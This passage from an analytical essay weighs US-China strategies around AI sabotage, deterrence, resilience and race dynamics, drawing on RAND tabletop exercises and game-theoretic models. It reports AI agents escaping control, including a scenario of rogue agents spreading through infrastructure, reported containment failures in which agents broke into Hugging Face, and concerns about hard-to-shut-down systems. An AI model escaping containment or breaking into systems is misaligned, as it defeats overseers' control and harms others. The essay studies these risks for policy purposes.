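Covert attacks can still start a larger conflict if the victim discovers them or blames the wrong country. Delaney imagines China secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the power grid. The victim may not know whether the damage is a crime or the start of a war. Since the same computers may serve businesses and armed forces, the victim could also see an attack on AI as an attack on its economy or its military.

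Hendrycks and Khoja argue that untraceable sabotage may still deter. But it makes a conflict harder to contain, because the victim doesn't know whom to negotiate with.

Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would look less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Mueller adds that either country might attack the other's AI sector in such a war to coerce it or weaken its economy. But a threat that is believable only during a war gives a developer little reason to stop in peacetime.

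### What happens when people play it out

RAND has tested reactions to some of these problems in a series of exercises about AGI. Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. A facilitator plays the American national security adviser, and the participants discuss a crisis that develops over two turns and recommend what the president should do. Note-takers record the discussion.

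*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims to have crossed a threshold for AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Participants first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims. Their advice then depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of reaching AGI first would be. Those who expected a large advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity preferred an understanding with Beijing. Participants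 often suggested investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations to help American companies.

This fits the sabotage inequality, in which the decision depends on D. It also suggests that a believable Chinese project might lead the United States to speed up its own AI development before turning to sabotage. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that it would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. In a real crisis, officials who would normally question a plan to attack might therefore have less time to do so.

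The other scenario, Robot Insurgency, begins with a massive cyber attack on the United States that the government struggles to attribute. About a week later in game time, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the scenario in another *Infinite Potential* report.

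The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an AI model and help establish who was behind an attack. But they noted that most people with these skills work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. Many also thought existing capabilities would be inadequate against such an attack.

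A government whose AI data centres suddenly failed would face much the same uncertainty as these participants did in their first turn. It might retaliate against China for something that criminals or an escaped agent had done, or miss a Chinese attempt to signal that it had gone too far. The comparison is only partial, because Smith and colleagues wrote about a cyber attack on the whole country, not sabotage of an AI project. An attack limited to one company's training run would give investigators fewer clues but more time.

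Games like these are good for finding out which questions people will ask in a crisis and what information they will lack. Smith and colleagues use them for this purpose and put off looking for trends until RAND has run each scenario more often. Ten runs of two scenarios cannot show how likely a war would be. Because every participant advised the American president and China's actions came from a script, the results also cannot show whether Beijing would believe an American threat. The participants were choosing partly from options that their fictional staff had prepared, and none of them faced real consequences.

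Abecassis reports that in two other tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often attacked each other's AI projects covertly, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyber attacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he concedes that his sample was small. These results fit neither side of the debate well, because the sabotage did not produce the restraint that MAIM is meant to create, and the covert attacks settled into a stable pattern rather than growing into a war. However, players may find it easier than governments to treat sabotage as a normal part of competition.

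### The American options and a Chinese reply

In an August 2026 report, CNAS recommended an exercise on how to stop China from developing AGI and a study of the options, from diplomacy and espionage to cyber attack and military force. It also recommended preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China built it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China on AI.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If the United States could steal a Chinese AGI soon after China completed it, D would be smaller and bombing would be harder to justify. A commenter on the article by Wildeford and Delaney counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it reduces the gap between the two states. Because theft destroys nothing, it is less provocative and more believable than a strike. But theft may come too late if the owner can use a short lead to do something irreversible, and it increases the number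 of states with a dangerous system.

Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, responded by calling talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It warned that the report's ideas could reach official policy, noting that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later served in the White House. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids a strategic threat.

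The newspaper said the report advocated strikes, which goes further than the report's recommendation to run an exercise. The misreading suggests that even hypothetical planning can look like preparation for war when a think tank's staff move in and out of government. American officials may therefore send threats they never intended. Conversely, Beijing could dismiss a deliberate American threat as more think-tank talk.

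The reply does not reveal what the Chinese government would do if the United States attacked. Global Times pointed to the danger of war between nuclear powers but did not threaten any specific retaliation, such as attacks on American data centres. Nor did it discuss whether an American superintelligence would justify Chinese sabotage. Having called such attacks terrorism, the newspaper would find it awkward to defend China's right to carry them out, and MAIM needs both countries to claim that right. But governments have abandoned awkward positions before, and China's military planners may not share the newspaper's view.

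### Is a race without threats any safer?

Critics who stress the dangers of sabotage have to compare it with what would happen without it. *Against racing to AGI* holds that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, and a frightened state might attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM.

The argument is right about the motive. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state that believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". He also expects competition to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable because each side would know better what to expect. But rivals who fear attack have a reason to hide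 their progress.

But a policy of sabotage can also add to the danger. It gives armed forces a reason to prepare attacks on data centres and treat them as routine, and it leads each side to expect them. Whether the policy reduces the overall risk depends on how many races it prevents. Suppose that without it there is a 90% chance of a race, and a 10% chance that a race leads to a serious attack. The overall chance of an attack is then 9%. If the policy raises the chance that a race leads to an attack to 40%, it makes an attack less likely only if the chance of a race falls below 22.5%, which means the threat has to prevent more than three-quarters of the races that would otherwise happen.

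If fear would lead states to attack in 30% of races anyway, the threat needs to prevent only a quarter of them. This is the strongest case for MAIM, and it assumes that rivals will see an uncontrolled race as a threat to their survival. Mueller doubts that AI will make deterrence less effective at preventing wars unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Anyone who wants to make sabotage threats more believable by spreading that belief should therefore count the extra attacks it could cause, including attacks by states that have made no threat.

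## Can resilience and restraint deter better than threats of sabotage?

Instead of threatening its rival's data centres, a state can let the rival build whatever it likes and concentrate on making an attack fail. It is then trying to deter a hostile use of AI, or an attack on its own AI industry. Two RAND proposals take this approach: AGI Rideout, by Frelinger and Mueller, and Resilient Equilibrium, by Mazarr. Both rely heavily on deterrence by denial, and neither requires the defender to decide whether the rival's latest project has crossed a red line.

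### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching missiles on the first warning. A state can risk this only if it has a second-strike capability. Frelinger and Mueller are inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as it can. They say their strategy is neither a plan to win the race nor a way to slow it.

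The strategy is to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack on it would disrupt American progress less, and to develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities as they appear. If China's AI became better at detecting submarines, for example, the United States could respond with quieter submarines and more decoys, without needing to stop China from training models.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique that deserves some caution, reports that the resilience measures include dispersal, hardening, spare capacity and protection for staff. It also reports that Frelinger and Mueller propose two new agencies, one of them an intelligence centre that would look for destabilising military uses of AI.

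Resilience can weaken the incentive to strike first by making sabotage less likely to succeed and by reducing the harm that a rival's superintelligence would do to the saboteur. In the earlier example, a saboteur with an 80% chance of success would attack if it thought the chance of a major war was below 16%. If the developer disperses its computers and cuts the chance of success to 30%, that threshold falls to 6%. If the saboteur has also protected its own nuclear forces and power grid, so that the harm from the rival's superintelligence would be 40 rather than 100, the threshold falls to 2.4%.

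Only the saboteur can take that second step. So if the United States wants China to leave American data centres alone, it has an interest in China being hard to disarm, though few American politicians would want to defend that position in public.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's strategy has four elements:

1. Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.
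2. Intelligence. The United States learns as much as it can about China's AI, watches for misuse and loss of control, and improves its ability to trace attacks.
3. Investment. The United States spends enough on developing and applying AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. Resilience. The United States hides, disperses and defends its AI infrastructure. It also strengthens the rest of society through better cyber security, public training, disaster recovery and practice at working with damaged systems.

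Mazarr's strategy centres on resilience, but he would combine denial with the threat of retaliation. He wants the United States to be able to retaliate with many different tools, so that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack that superintelligence had made possible. In his view, guaranteed retaliation was the real source of the nuclear peace.

He also expects a series of "threat moments", perhaps starting within months, in which somebody uses AI to design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, or an AI system causes harm on its own. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks would come from great powers. A good public health system might help against a terrorist with a pathogen, but threatening Chinese data centres would not.

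The promise of restraint is the weakest element. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, and a promise would hardly stop a state that had decided to strike. It could still lower the rival's estimate of how likely it is to be attacked even if it behaves, provided that the state's other actions are consistent with the promise. If American forces were rehearsing strikes on data centres, the promise would do little to reassure the rival.

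The investment Mazarr recommends could also undermine the restraint. If each country is determined not to fall behind and neither knows exactly how advanced the other is, both will be inclined to hurry. Mazarr can accept this haste only because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so that being a few months behind is not a disaster.

Frelinger and Mueller intend their strategy to work whatever course AI takes, but it still depends on having time to develop countermeasures. The main objection to both proposals, raised in the anonymous critique, is that AI systems that improve themselves could outpace any countermeasures, in which case riding out the transition might only postpone defeat.

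| | AGI Rideout | Resilient Equilibrium | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterred act | AI-fuelled conflict | Attacks with AI and attacks on AI projects | A bid for dominance |
| Limits on what a rival may build | None | None | No project that could bring dominance |
| Treatment of data centres | Make them resilient | Disperse, hide and defend them | Leave them open to sabotage |
| Speed of AI progress | Any speed that leaves time for countermeasures | Gradual and uneven | Fast enough for a lead to be decisive, but slow enough for rivals to notice |

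### How a rival reads a hardened data centre

Mazarr and MAIM conflict directly in the third row of the table. Mazarr wants to protect AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. Under MAIM, the same protection deprives a rival of its means of stopping a bid for dominance, and may look like preparation for one. The anonymous critique also raises this second problem against Rideout, suggesting that Beijing could see American hardening as evidence of offensive intent.

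Hardening data centres is weaker evidence of a bid for dominance when governments with no such intent also commonly do it. Suppose that Beijing initially sees a 10% chance that the United States is making such a bid, and that a government making one would harden its data centres 90% of the time. If only 10% of other governments would do so, seeing the United States harden its data centres should raise Beijing's estimate to 50%. If 60% of them would, because they fear drones, the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

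Iran's strikes on Amazon have pushed the world towards the second case. A government can also make its hardening less alarming by protecting ordinary cloud services first and building at a steady pace, since suddenly moving one company's research computers into a mountain would be much harder to explain.

Part of the conflict would remain even if nobody misread anything, because hardening rules out the milder options on MAIM's escalation ladder and leaves a saboteur to choose between using missiles and doing nothing. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that frightened states will turn to sabotage anyway, the eventual attack could be more violent.

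Mazarr replies that missile strikes are hardly an option, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dispersing the targets would make this even harder. But MAIM's supporters worry most about one company being about to finish a superintelligence at one site, and in that case a saboteur wouldn't need to hit hundreds of targets.

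### What evidence would favour resilience or sabotage

The choice depends partly on how large the first mover's advantage is and how long it lasts, so the gap between the leading developer and the rest is worth watching. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on AISI's hacking test. If the gap stayed at seven months while AI took over more of the research, a follower could expect to catch up soon after each advance, which would favour resilience. MAIM would look more necessary if the leader's progress in those seven months grew from one generation of models to several.

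How quickly defenders can respond also matters. Suppose a leading state finds a new way to break into power grids every 60 days, and its rival needs 21 days to repair each flaw. The rival is exposed about a third of the time. If automated research gives the leading state a new method every 6 days, the rival is always exposed unless it speeds up its repairs too. Submarine detection is different because the leading state has to build and deploy sensors, which takes years even if AI designs them quickly. Resilience is therefore more likely to work against new hardware than against new software.

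The value of finishing first also depends on what happens afterwards. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries compete over the net benefits of AI, meaning its gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that copes well with AI accidents could overtake one that developed the technology first. If AI added 3% a year to the output of two equally large economies, but accidents subtracted 0.5 percentage points a year from one and 1.5 from the other, the first would be about 22% larger after 20 years. This is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it would do little to reassure a government that expects to lose its independence within a year.

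Even with evidence of a large first-mover advantage, MAIM would be justified only if sabotage could delay a rival long enough to be useful. Striking one or two giant sites might delay the United States by only weeks. A state that fears a decisive American lead but can't prevent it by sabotage would do better to protect its nuclear forces and networks, even if it accepts everything MAIM's proposers say about superintelligence.

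### Deterring attacks on AI companies

A state that adopts either RAND strategy still has to protect its own AI industry from rivals. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to do this. A state can make attacks look likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make the status quo more attractive to rivals, for example by sharing technology or being open about its projects.

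Gekker and colleagues concentrate on retaliation. Protecting AI has been a US intelligence priority since 2024, but the government has never said how it would respond to a state that stole model weights or sabotaged a data centre, and no office is responsible for working that out. Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely secret strategy for officials and a shorter public declaration for rivals. The declaration would specify which acts the United States will not accept but leave some doubt about its exact response.

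They want the response to be proportionate to the offence, which might be theft, sabotage, tampering with the supply chain or coercion of AI staff. Their examples of penalties are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are much milder than the massive retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney sketched. A modest penalty is a more credible threat and is less likely to start a war. Proportionate penalties can also discourage an offender from doing further harm, as in criminal law. If stealing a model and wrecking the data centre brought the same penalty, a thief who had already taken the model would have no extra reason to leave the building intact.

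Attribution is less of a problem than it first appears. Gekker and colleagues say the American government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation, but has more trouble proving it in public. The size of the penalty needed therefore depends on how much proof the government requires before it acts. If a stolen model is worth $5 billion to the thief, and the government can prove guilt publicly in 40% of cases, the penalty has to exceed $12.5 billion. If the government is willing to act on private evidence, and has sufficient evidence in 90% of cases, a penalty of about $5.6 billion is enough. But allies may not join sanctions when they can't see the evidence.

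A rival can reasonably doubt whether Washington would risk a confrontation over a private company's property. The company may not want a confrontation either, particularly if it does business abroad. Gekker and colleagues recommend settling in advance what security measures companies must take and what help the government owes them. Otherwise a company could spend less on guards and encryption and rely on the government to deter thieves.

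They also recognise that naming AI assets as strategic shows rivals which ones are valuable, and perhaps which are vulnerable. A broad declaration about theft and sabotage would reveal less than a list of protected sites.

A harder objection is that the United States may also want to spy on, steal from or sabotage China's AI programmes. Mazarr wants the fullest possible knowledge of those programmes, and CNAS has recommended preparing to steal a Chinese AGI. Washington could tolerate ordinary espionage and punish only sabotage and the theft of model weights, but it would then have to forgo both itself.

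Expert support for such a strategy is a little uncertain. Gekker and colleagues rank it first for importance in their summary table but tenth in its section heading, and it isn't among their ten most cost-effective priorities. They hope only to make attacks rarer and less severe, which seems realistic, since frontier models are valuable enough to keep attracting thieves.

### When both states would rather hold back

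Resilience does not stop the race, so both states may keep taking risks that neither would choose if it could trust the other to hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to work out when the two states would prefer joint restraint.

In the basic model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

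Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains on average by improving its chance of coming first. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the left side is 20. The table shows one country's average result at two levels of shared cost.

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
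| It holds back alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when mutual restraint would have given them 60. When c is 30, a country does best to hold back if its rival does, since accelerating alone would bring 50 rather than 60. But if the rival accelerates, it does better to accelerate too. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make restraint stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the countries will choose it.

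This is why trust and verification matter so much. Let t be the chance, in one country's eyes, that the other will hold back. A little algebra on the model shows that holding back is worthwhile if

t > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

If c is 30, each country has to be more than 67% confident that the other won't accelerate. If c were 100, 20% would be enough. Inspections raise this confidence directly, so even imperfect ones could lift it above the threshold. They aren't sufficient in the prisoner's dilemma, because each country wants to accelerate even if it is certain that the other won't. A penalty of slightly more than 10 on a country that accelerated alone would remove that incentive, and it could be a trade penalty rather than an attack.

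Resilience can make joint restraint easier or harder. If a country protects itself so well that coming second is worth 60 rather than 20, the confidence it needs when c is 30 falls from 67% to 33%. In this case, Mazarr's strategy and an agreement to slow down support each other. But resilience to accidents also lowers c, because an AI disaster would do less harm. If c fell from 30 to 15 and B stayed at 20, the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that wants joint restraint should worry a little about making a reckless race more survivable, although it would be strange to leave its own people exposed just to make itself more cautious.

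Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Cooperation then depends on what countries gain in the meantime. In the version where each country picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint can hold in the prisoner's dilemma above if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and holding back together is worth at least 1.1 a year more to a country than accelerating alone. If the annual chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 10. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant. But holding back together has to be worth more in the meantime than accelerating alone, which is doubtful if faster development brings in more customers.

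Countries that can change the pace of their AI development can punish cheating by accelerating in response. This deters cheating only if each country can detect the other's acceleration. That again requires verification, and it is hard to inspect data centres without exposing their secrets.

In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would use watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to profitable markets. The cartel could make it easier to limit military uses, but a civilian laboratory that automated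 its own research could comply with every rule and still alarm its rivals.

Abraham and colleagues' model makes some strong assumptions. It gives both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the risks, but participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop warned against treating US-China competition as a simple or symmetric race. If Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building AGI first, it might lose little by holding back on frontier models, while Washington might lose more. The model also assumes that a second country's acceleration adds nothing to the danger. If it added more than 20 in the example, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival was racing.

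### What resilience can't prevent

None of these measures against a rival stops a state's own developers from losing control of an AI system. According to LawAI (2026), at least four organisations (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AISI) announced serious containment failures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without help from a foreign attacker, so a promise from Beijing not to sabotage American laboratories would not have prevented the break-in.

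General resilience can limit the damage. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, described by Smith and colleagues, wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber attacks, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. These measures would help against a rogue AI agent as well as a foreign attack. They might not be enough against a superintelligence that could adapt to each defence, which is what most worries people who want to slow AI development.

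*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that benefiting from AI requires both enough stability among competing actors and a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives. It treats the two as interdependent, since stability makes it possible to build the second. Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium mostly address stability, though Mazarr includes work on aligning and controlling AI in his resilience programme. Joint restraint could give researchers more time for that work.

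Some forms of resilience could make a loss of control worse. A network of hidden data centres, with their own power supplies and spare copies of every model, would be hard for an enemy to stop, but also for its owner to shut down. A central off switch would help the owner stop an escaped system, but a foreign saboteur who gained access to it could halt the entire programme at once.
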